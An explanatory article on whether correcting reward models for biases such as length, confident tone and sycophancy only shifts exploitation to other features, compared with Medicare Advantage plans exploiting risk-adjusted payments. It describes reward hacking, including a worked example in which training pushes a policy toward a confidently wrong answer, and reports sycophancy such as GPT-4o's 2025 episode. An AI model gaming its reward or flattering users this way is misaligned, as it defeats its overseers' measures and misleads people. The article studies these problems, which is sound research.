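# Does correcting a reward model for known biases only move the exploitation elsewhere?

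## Reward models and risk-adjusted payments: the background

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a language model's answer a numerical score estimating how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use these scores to train language models to produce high-scoring answers more often. The scores have known faults. For example, a long or confident-sounding answer can score well even if it is wrong. Developers who find such a fault usually correct it, for instance by subtracting points for length, and then train on the corrected score. It is unsettled whether this improves the answers or only leads to answers that score well through some other fault.

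Public health insurance has had the same problem for longer. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays private insurers more for members who are ill. It also compares hospitals by their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Insurers and hospitals responded partly by selecting patients whom these formulas misprice and partly by recording more diagnoses. Economists have studied this selection since the 1980s.

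### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and developers can use that check as the reward. A learned reward remains useful for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a test, such as tone or helpfulness.

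The raw material is a set of comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that the choice between answers A and B depends on the scores as follows:

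P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent.

To build the reward model, developers attach a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number instead of text. They then train the whole model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means lowering the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each comparison. The loss is 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 3.05 when the rejected answer leads by three points, so the largest adjustments come from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

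Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing. The comparisons also leave open what the score depends on, which is a more serious problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, and that more data does not solve this. Suppose the careful answers in a data set also tend to be the long ones. A reward for care and a reward for length then fit the annotators' choices about equally well, and the fitted model may reward both. Length would be a spurious feature here, meaning a property that raises the score without making the answer better.

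### How a policy is trained on the reward

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. Write p₀(y) for the probability of answer y before training on the reward and p(y) for its probability afterwards. Developers do not simply look for the policy with the highest average score. They maximise

average of r(y) under p − β × KL(p, p₀).

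The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy p has moved from its starting point p₀. It is the average of log[p(y) / p₀(y)] over answers y drawn from p, and it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats β as the control parameter for drift from the starting policy.

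This problem has an exact solution:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove the formula, let q(y) be its right-hand side. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[q(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in p₀ and leaves β log Z − β × KL(p, q). The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals q, so p = q maximizes the objective.

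So training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An invented example shows what this does to a faulty score. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy has two possible answers:

- "Canberra, I think."
- "Sydney is without question the capital of Australia, and as the country's largest and best-known city it has long been the centre of national life."

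The policy starts with an 80 per cent chance of giving the Canberra answer. The reward model, which overrates long and confident text, scores Canberra at 1 and Sydney at 2. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of Sydney against Canberra by exp(2), or about 7.4. The chance of the Sydney answer rises from 20 to 65 per cent, so the share of correct answers falls from 80 to 35 per cent, while the average score rises from 1.2 to 1.65.

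A higher β would have limited the damage. The Sydney answer reaches 93 per cent at β = 0.25 but only 29 per cent at β = 2. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues conclude from this that the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order when someone edits a reward, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

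Developers cannot list every possible answer, so they use procedures that approximate the exact solution. Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several answers to the same prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and adjusts the policy to make the above-average answers more likely, usually under a KL penalty. Either procedure can expose the fault in the example. Best-of-N selects the Sydney answer whenever it is among the draws, which happens 59 per cent of the time with four draws and 97 per cent with sixteen.

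### Reward hacking

The Australian example is a case of reward hacking. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance according to the true reward. The true reward is the quality that the reward model is meant to measure, which in this example is correctness.

Real cases usually take longer to go wrong. Early in training, the score and the true quality tend to rise together, because a reward model captures much of what people want. Later the score keeps climbing while quality levels off and then declines. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that over-optimises gets better at earning a high score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score was never quite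 the right target. Lambert connects the pattern with Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy and holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

Measuring the pattern is expensive because every point on the curve needs fresh human judgements of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels, then optimised against the proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score followed a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N, but in both cases the curve's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the effect could be described with a formula. This paper became the standard reference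 on the subject, but it studies a proxy that stays the same throughout optimisation. A developer who corrects a known fault changes the proxy, and the old proxy's curve can't be used to predict where the new one will fail.

Three biases recur in the research on correction: length, confident tone and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who corrects a reward track at least these three. Fein and colleagues tested for all of them in five reward models, four of which were at or near the state of the art at the time.

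Fein and colleagues found that reward models can be biased toward either long or short answers. On school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with two versions of a correct one, a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five models did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but often chose it when it was padded, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, scored concise wrong answers above long correct ones.

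Fein and colleagues found that a confident tone raised the score in all five reward models they tested. When they put a phrase of doubt before the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the higher score to the one without the expression of doubt, although a wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a warning.

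Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It made the news in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led the model to endorse even grandiose claims and encourage a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet. To measure sycophancy in reward models, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best model agreed with the wrong suggestion 24 per cent of the time, and the worst 63 per cent. Because each model had passed the same questions without the suggestion, an inability to identify the correct answer does not explain the result.

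### How Medicare pays private plans

People in Medicare can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals a fee for each service, or Medicare Advantage, in which it pays a private health plan a fixed sum for each member. The private plan must provide the benefits that traditional Medicare covers. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a status report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, 55 per cent of eligible people were in private plans in 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2018. MedPAC expects the plans to receive $615 billion in 2026, an average of $16,242 per member.

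In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues describe how the fixed sum works. Medicare computes a risk score for each person, with an average of one, and multiplies it by a benchmark amount for the county. If the benchmark were $10,000, a plan would receive $25,000 for a member with a score of 2.5. The plan keeps whatever it does not spend on the member's care and bears the loss if the care costs more. The current rules add bids, rebates and quality bonuses, but the risk score still scales the payment.

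A plan may not turn applicants away, but it can influence who applies through its advertising, its choice of doctors and hospitals, and extras such as gym memberships. This made the original formula a poor one, because until 2000 the risk score depended mainly on age, sex, disability and a few similar facts, which together explained about 1 per cent of the variation in people's medical spending. A plan received the same payment for a healthy woman of 75 as for a woman of the same age with heart failure. Researchers found that plans were enrolling people who cost considerably less than the formula predicted.

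Medicare responded with risk adjustment, which changes the payment according to how ill the person is. In 2000, a tenth of the payment began to depend on hospital records. The main reform came in 2004, with a formula that sorted roughly 15,000 diagnosis codes into seventy disease categories. Each category in a person's records added to the score once, however many times the diagnosis appeared. The formula determined 30 per cent of the risk score in 2004 and all of it by 2007. Medicare has revised it since, and plans moved fully to the latest version in 2026.

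The 2004 formula explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the next year's spending among people in traditional Medicare, up from 1 per cent. According to studies that Brown and colleagues cite, insurers can predict at least 20 to 25 per cent. An insurer could therefore still know more about a person's likely costs than the payment reflected.

Risk-adjusted hospital mortality applies the same idea to quality of care. An assessor uses the ages, diagnoses and other characteristics of a hospital's patients to predict how many would die at an average hospital, then compares the prediction with the number who died. A hospital's result improves if its care improves, but also if its patients are healthier than their records suggest or if more complete records raise the number of predicted deaths.

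### How the two cases correspond

The 2004 reform and a length penalty in a reward both correct a measure that was found to depend on the wrong things. Each does so using a measured quantity, called the adjustment variable. Their parts correspond as follows.

| Role | Medicare Advantage | Language model training |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | Payment formula | Reward, including any correction |
| What responds to the measure | Health plan | Policy |
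| What the measure should track | Patient's actual cost | True reward |
| Adjustment variable | Recorded diagnoses | A measured feature, such as the number of tokens (word pieces) in an answer |

Patient cost and true reward are alike only in that each is the quantity a measure should match. A developer wants true reward to be high, whereas Medicare does not want its patients to be expensive. But the errors have the same form. Medicare loses money when it pays more for a member than the member costs, and a developer gets a worse policy when an answer's score exceeds its quality.

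Both measures are also fitted to one group and applied to another. Medicare did not require the private plans to report their costs, so it estimated the 2004 formula on people in traditional Medicare and applied it to people in the plans. Developers fit a reward model to answers collected in advance and apply it to the policy's answers during training. In both cases the measure may fit the first group well and the second badly, and the plan or the policy has some power to change the second group.

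Any correction raises two questions. The first is whether the optimiser, meaning the plan's managers or the training procedure, moves to features that the correction leaves out. In Medicare Advantage, this would mean enrolling members who are ill enough to bring in a high payment but cost less than their risk score predicts, which MedPAC calls favourable selection. In the Australian example, suppose the developer subtracts 0.06 points per word. The long Sydney answer drops from 2 points to 0.5, below Canberra. But the policy might also produce a third answer, "Sydney, without question", which scores 1.4 before the penalty because of its confident tone. After the penalty for its three words, it scores 1.22, against 0.82 for "Canberra, I think", so a wrong answer still scores highest even though the length penalty worked as intended.

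The optimiser may also manipulate the adjustment variable itself. A health plan can raise its payment without enrolling anyone new by recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, for its existing members, a practice known as upcoding. In recent years Medicare has paid more for people in private plans than it would have spent on them in the traditional programme, and MedPAC names favourable selection and more intensive recording of diagnoses as the two largest reasons. The equivalent of upcoding for a language model is less obvious, since the developer's own software counts the tokens.

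## How a known bias is removed from a reward

A developer who knows that a reward model overrates some feature can adjust the model's score, retrain the model, alter its internal computations or change the preference data it learns from. The simplest corrections adjust the score and leave the model unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting for one feature can push the policy toward a correlated one. Several published methods also only partly correct the bias they target.

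### The general form

Write f(y) for the measured amount of the feature in answer y, such as its number of tokens. The basic correction for a single feature is

corrected reward = r(y) − g × f(y).

The number g is the charge for each unit of the feature. A developer can pick it by hand or estimate it by regression on fixed test data, meaning a set of answers collected in advance. The regression finds the straight line that best predicts the score from the feature, and g is the slope of that line:

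g = Cov(r, f) / Var(f).

The covariance Cov(r, f) is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to score higher, and the variance Var(f) measures how much the feature varies. After the subtraction, the covariance between score and feature is Cov(r, f) − g × Var(f), which is zero.

Suppose four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens score 1, 2, 2 and 3. A line fitted to these scores rises by 0.006 points per token, and subtracting that amount for each token gives corrected scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. The 400-token answer ranked first before the correction, and the 200-token answer ranks first after it. Among these four answers, length no longer predicts the corrected score.

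A payment formula based on a regression works the same way. Medicare estimates the extra spending associated with each disease category and pays plans that amount. If heart failure is associated with $8,000 of extra spending, a plan receives $8,000 more for a member who has it. The plan's gain or loss on each member is then the part of the cost that the recorded diagnoses do not predict. Among the people whose records Medicare used to estimate the formula, this remainder is uncorrelated with the diagnoses, just as the corrected reward is uncorrelated with length.

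The regression cannot tell an undeserved bonus from a deserved one. Suppose the score is r = q + b × f, where q is the true quality of the answer and b is the undeserved bonus per unit of the feature. The slope is then

g = b + Cov(q, f) / Var(f).

This equals b only if quality and the feature are uncorrelated in the data. If careful answers tend to be longer, g is too large, and the correction takes away points that careful answers deserved. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the correct correlation between length and reward may not be zero, because thorough answers tend to be longer and some users ask for long ones.

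### Corrections for length

The fixed penalty needs only the length of the answer and a value of g that the developer chooses. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, a value from earlier work. A value of g chosen for one reward model does not carry over well to another, because reward models use very different scales. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, Fein and colleagues found that the preferred answer led the rejected one by an average of about 20 points in one model and 0.005 points in another. A penalty of half a point for 500 extra characters would be trivial in the first model but overwhelming in the second.

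A 2024 method called ODIN corrects for length bias during the reward model's training. It gives the model two output layers, or heads, which share the rest of the network. Training pushes one head to correlate with response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, while the two together must predict the annotators' choices. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other as the reward.

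Both methods treat the effect of length as linear, whereas Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small network to output a number that correlated with an answer's reward, given only the answer's length. In the resulting curve, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token that was right for short answers would therefore be too large for long ones. To remove the effect, they continued training the reward model on the annotators' choices while penalising any correlation between its scores and the small network's output. They alternated between training the two networks, eight steps at a time, so that the curve kept up with the changing reward model.

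Zhao and colleagues compared these three corrections on held-out comparisons, using reward models built on the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They reported accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that scored answers only by length, with longer answers scoring higher, would be 100 per cent accurate on the longer-preferred pairs and zero per cent accurate on the others.

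| Correction | Qwen, longer preferred (%) | Qwen, shorter preferred (%) | Gemma, longer preferred (%) | Gemma, shorter preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| Separate heads (ODIN) | 78.6 | 59.5 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The fitted curve came closest to closing the gap. None of the corrections changed overall accuracy much, because each gained about as much on one kind of pair as it lost on the other. Zhao and colleagues also used the Qwen reward models to label training data for a language model. Its answers averaged 254 tokens with the uncorrected reward and 174 with the fitted curve. The length-adjusted share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a fixed reference rose from 58.6 to 62.2 per cent.

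Local regression, a method by Huang and colleagues, also fits a curve but needs no retraining. It estimates the typical score of answers of similar length and subtracts that from each answer's score. Shinoda and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers in plainer and richer styles. A pair is easy if the right answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one, and hard if the wrong answer is. Without correction, the reward model FsfairX picked the right answer in 88 per cent of easy pairs and 50 per cent of hard ones. Local regression changed these figures to 60 and 80 per cent and left overall accuracy at 71 per cent. So the corrected model favoured plain answers, with a bias about half as large as its original bias toward elaborate ones.

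The fixed penalty could also overcorrect. Shinoda and colleagues had reward models choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. With a reward model called GRM, the best answer was longer than the worst in 55 per cent of cases before the correction, which is close to even, and in 26 per cent after it. With FsfairX, the same penalty per character lowered the share from 63 to 41 per cent.

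### Removing a direction from the activations

All these methods need a number for the feature, such as a token count, but hedging and confident tone are harder to count. Fein and colleagues therefore looked for the feature inside the reward model. As a reward model processes a text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. The last list, h, feeds the output layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. One can picture h as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a feature as a direction in that space.

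To find the direction, Fein and colleagues prepared two sets of answers that differed mainly in the feature. For hedging, one set began with an admission of doubt and the other gave the same answers directly. For length, they used padded and concise solutions like those in their mathematics test. They then computed

p = mean of h over answers with the feature − mean of h over answers without it,

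and rescaled p to length one. This is a difference-of-means probe. The correction replaces h with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Here p·h measures how far h extends along the direction p, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the correction removes all of h's component along p. To remove several directions at once, the researchers first made them perpendicular to one another so that no component was subtracted twice.

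If the output layer computes r = w·h + c, with weights w and a constant c, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − α(w·p)(p·h).

This has the same general form, where the feature f is now p·h, the model's internal measure of length or hedging, and the penalty g is α(w·p). The penalty comes from the reward model's weights, so the developer does not have to estimate how the score depends on length.

Fein and colleagues applied the method to three Skywork reward models, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model. In the table below, the length gap is accuracy on padded correct answers minus accuracy on concise ones, so a positive gap means that padding raised accuracy. The hedging penalty is the drop in accuracy when a correct answer began with a phrase of doubt. All figures are in percentage points.

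| Reward model | Length gap before | Length gap after | Hedging penalty before | Hedging penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The hedging penalty almost disappeared. The length gap shrank in every model, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. The same procedure worked on DeBERTa, which rewarded length, and on the newer models, which penalised it. In DeBERTa it closed the gap by removing padded answers' advantage, so accuracy on these fell from 84 to 47 per cent. The model was already at chance on concise answers, and removing the bias could not give it the ability to judge them.

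Correcting a reward model's bias against hedging could go too far and make it favour hedged answers everywhere. To check, Fein and colleagues separated the questions on which a model ranked the correct answer first from those on which it did not. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version about 99 per cent of the time in both groups. After the correction, it did so for 65 per cent of the questions on which it ranked the correct answer first and 34 per cent of the others. Its preference for a direct tone now depended on whether it ranked the correct answer first, as it should, but it scored the hedged version higher on about a third of the questions it got right.

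The removal strength α mattered more for explicit statements of confidence. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and measured whether the label that earned the highest reward tracked the model's accuracy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing them at half strength left it unchanged. The directions in that model evidently carried information about correctness as well as a bias, so removing them fully overcorrected.

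The method also reduced position bias, a tendency to score an answer differently depending on its place in a list of options, but it did so unevenly across models. On school mathematics questions with four options, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0. With the length, hedging and position corrections all applied, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

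### Sycophancy and model style

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases because removing one or a few directions reduces them. They classify sycophancy and sensitivity to model style as high-complexity.

For sycophancy, the researchers computed the direction that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. Removing this direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in many cases, but it also reduced agreement with right ones. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B originally agreed with 37 per cent of wrong suggestions on questions it could answer alone, and with 57 per cent of right suggestions on questions it could not. The correction lowered these figures to 16 and 17 per cent. The AllenAI model did worse on the mathematics questions, where the correction raised its agreement with wrong suggestions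 from 76 to 89 per cent and lowered its agreement with right ones from 96 to 28 per cent.

A further test by Fein and colleagues helps explain this. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish two kinds of answer using a reward model's activations, then removed the direction it had used and trained another on what remained. They scored each classifier from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). For length in the AllenAI model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so almost all the information about length lay along one direction. Even before any direction was removed, the classifiers scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so a correction that subtracts agreement removes both.

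A reward model is sensitive to model style if it gives higher or lower scores to text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

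There is less evidence that style resists correction than that sycophancy does. Fein and colleagues argue that a single direction cannot capture style because it is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt, but they report no attempt to project it out of the reward. Their classifier results are also ambiguous. The scores for style started between 0.66 and 0.85 and mostly fell close to chance after one removal, much like the scores for position in two of the reward models. The researchers present the division as a description of which biases their method corrected, and that is the safest way to read it.

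### Edits to neurons and sparse features

Shinoda and colleagues made smaller edits, to single neurons, each of which contributes one number to the activations. They targeted five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. When the reward model scored a new answer, they set each of these neurons to its median value over the examples. The neurons then had the same values for every answer, so they could not contribute to a difference in score.

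The edits affected 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1 per cent in FsfairX. They did little harm but barely reduced the length bias. In FsfairX, they raised accuracy on pairs whose better answer was shorter from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent, whereas the fixed penalty raised it to 85.1. On pairs whose better answer was longer, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while the neuron edits did not lower it. The edits for paragraphs slightly lowered accuracy in both models on the pairs they were supposed to help.

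Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a list in which only a few entries are active at a time. The hope is that single entries will then correspond to recognisable properties. Liu and colleagues did not leave this to chance. They trained particular entries to follow named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and used rewritten answers to establish which way each entry should move. For each attribute they computed C, the covariance between the activations and that entry, and changed the weights of the output layer to

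w′ = w − λ × [(w·C) / (C·C)] × C.

At λ = 1, this gives the same rewards as removing the direction C with Fein and colleagues' formula. The methods differ in how they find the direction and choose the strength. Liu and colleagues chose the λ that changed the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a set limit. For a new set of answers, their method ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores, then combines several edits. It does not need labels showing which answers are better.

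Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent on a set of human comparisons in which style conflicted with preference, and from 67.0 to 73.9 per cent on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. The choice of direction was critical, as Liu and colleagues gained at most 0.6 points when they made single edits along the autoencoder's own directions.

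They also trained two small language models with GRPO on one of the edited reward models. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited one. An AI judge found less sycophancy in both language models under the edited reward, with quality higher in one and almost unchanged in the other. This is a better result for sycophancy than Fein and colleagues obtained. But we can't tell from a lower rate of sycophancy whether the language models also became less willing to accept a user's correct suggestion, which was the side effect Fein and colleagues found.

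### Changing the preference data

A developer can also try to stop the bias from forming. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways preference data can teach a reward model to favor a spurious feature. The preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with something valuable, as length does with care, so that the model learns to reward both. More data from the same source would not help in either case.

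Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the spurious feature. Each answer in the pair is labelled the winner half the time. If the reward model scores them m points apart, the average loss on the pair is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss is 1.55 when the two scores differ by three points and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when they are equal, so training pushes the scores together. A tie has no effect if the model already gives its two answers equal scores, and Moya and colleagues used this to select the most useful ties.

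They tested the selection by training a one-billion-parameter language model directly on preference pairs, using the policy's own probabilities as the reward. In one task the model had to recommend a hotel. Price, distance and star rating affected the hotel's value, while seven other facts, such as the age of the building, were only correlated with it in the training data. The test data reversed those seven correlations. With 500 selected ties the model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for 500 ties drawn at random. In a second task, where the spurious feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68 and 59 per cent.

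The researchers could create exact ties in these tasks because they controlled the spurious facts. Ties made from ordinary preference data may not be exact, since a rewrite that shortens an answer may also remove something useful. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from such data.

Another approach keeps the existing comparisons but reweights them. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving each training comparison more weight would change a reward model's errors on the easy and hard pairs in RM-Bench. They then solved for the weights that should make the model worse on the easy pairs and better on the hard ones, and retrained the model with them. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A version with more detailed targets gained 10.2 points on the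 hard pairs and lost 5.6 on the easy ones. Its overall accuracy improved slightly on RM-Bench but fell by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

A reward model can gain on hard pairs by judging content better or by coming to favour plain answers, and accuracy on the hard pairs alone does not distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues quote results in which SteerRM, a method that uses sparse autoencoders, gained 10.3 points on the hard pairs and lost 5.5 on the easy ones. Liu and colleagues' main comparison covers only the hard pairs of RM-Bench, so part of their 8.3-point gain may come from favouring plain answers.

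### What formal guarantees assume

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that spurious properties can in principle be separated from genuine ones. They assume that hidden variables generate each text and can all be recovered from it, and that the developer has a measurement of the bias, such as answer length. A hidden variable is defined as spurious if it depends statistically on this measurement and as genuine if it does not. If changes in the measurement affect the spurious variables in sufficiently varied ways, a model that fits the data perfectly can recover all the information in the genuine variables and none from the spurious ones. A reward model trained on the recovered information would not respond to the bias.

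This definition of a genuine variable is strict. If careful answers tend to be longer in the data, care is statistically dependent on length and so counts as spurious under the theorem. The guarantee covers only independence from the measured feature, so the correction could also remove something valuable that is correlated with that feature.

Ng and colleagues approximate the perfect model with a neural network. They trained it on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers, then varied how often it did so in the tests. The lowest accuracy across these tests was 63 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 49 per cent for random scores. In another test, the subject of a shoe review was a misleading clue to whether the review was positive. The lowest accuracy there was 60 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the ordinary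 model.

A second theorem does not require measuring the bias. Its method compares several annotators, each of whom responds to some subset of the hidden variables, and keeps the variables that influence all of them. These are the genuine variables only if every annotator responds to all the genuine ones and no spurious variable influences every annotator. The theorem also assumes that each annotator's rating is a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. The method could remove one annotator's taste for bullet points, but if a confident tone sways all the annotators, it keeps confidence as part of what people want.

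## Health plans and the costs the payment formula leaves out

Most tests of corrected reward models use fixed test data, which can't change in response to the correction. Medicare's 2004 formula applied to private plans that had a financial reason to respond. Plans had gained by enrolling healthy people under the old formula, and under the new one they could gain by enrolling ill people who cost less than others with the same risk score. Brown and colleagues investigated whether plans changed whom they enrolled in this way, and whether the reform saved Medicare money.

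### Why a more accurate formula can cost more

They start from the fact that medical costs vary more among sick people than among healthy ones. Medicare cannot overpay by more than about $3,500 for someone with a risk score of 0.5, because that is roughly the whole payment and costs cannot fall below zero. People with a score of 5 cost far more on average, but some cost much less than others. If a plan could avoid the costliest tenth of this group, Medicare would overpay it by more than $9,000 a year for each of the rest. Thomas Scully, who ran Medicare's administering agency from 2001 to 2003, made the same point in 2011 when he said that no insurer could make $8,000 on a member who brought in only $8,000, so insurers now looked for patients who brought in $50,000.

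Brown and colleagues illustrate this with three types of people, each making up a third of the population. Type A has no recorded illness. Types B and C both have cancer, but B is in remission and C is in treatment. The plan can spend money to attract one type. Attracting healthy people costs 1 per member. Attracting one kind of cancer patient without the other is harder and costs 2.

The flat payment is the average cost of all three types, (5 + 6 + 13) / 3 = 8. The adjusted payment is 5 for a person with no recorded illness and (6 + 13) / 2 = 9.5 for a person with cancer.

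| | A: no recorded illness | B: cancer in remission | C: cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting this type | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan's profit under the flat payment of 8 | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Adjusted payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Plan's profit under the adjusted payment | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the flat payment, the plan attracts type A, and Medicare pays 8 for someone who costs 5, an overpayment of 3. If the plan kept the same members after the adjustment, the overpayment would fall to zero. But the plan now earns more from type B. Medicare pays 9.5 for a type B member who costs 6, so the overpayment rises to 3.5. The plan's profit falls from 2 to 1.5 because type B is more expensive to attract.

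The result depends on how much costs vary among people with cancer. If types B and C cost 7 and 12, the adjusted payment is still 9.5 and the plan still chooses type B, but the overpayment is 2.5, less than the original 3. As long as the two costs add up to 19, the overpayment for type B is half the difference between them. The adjustment therefore increases the overpayment only if the costs differ by more than 6. If they differ by less than 4, the overpayment does not cover the cost of attracting type B, and the plan does best by accepting all comers.

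### Who joined after 2004

Brown and colleagues used a yearly survey of about 11,000 people in Medicare, linked to Medicare's records. They had no cost data from the private plans, so among people who had spent a full year in traditional Medicare, they compared those who then joined a private plan with those who stayed. Their data for 1994 to 2006 included 1,531 moves into private plans. For the years before the reform, they calculated the risk score that the 2004 formula would have given each person.

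The table shows the average difference between people who joined a plan and people who stayed. All the figures describe the year before joining.

| Difference from people who stayed | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare spending | −$2,847 | −$3,020 |
| Risk score | −0.305 | −0.199 |
| Medicare spending, given the risk score | +$172 | −$1,046 |

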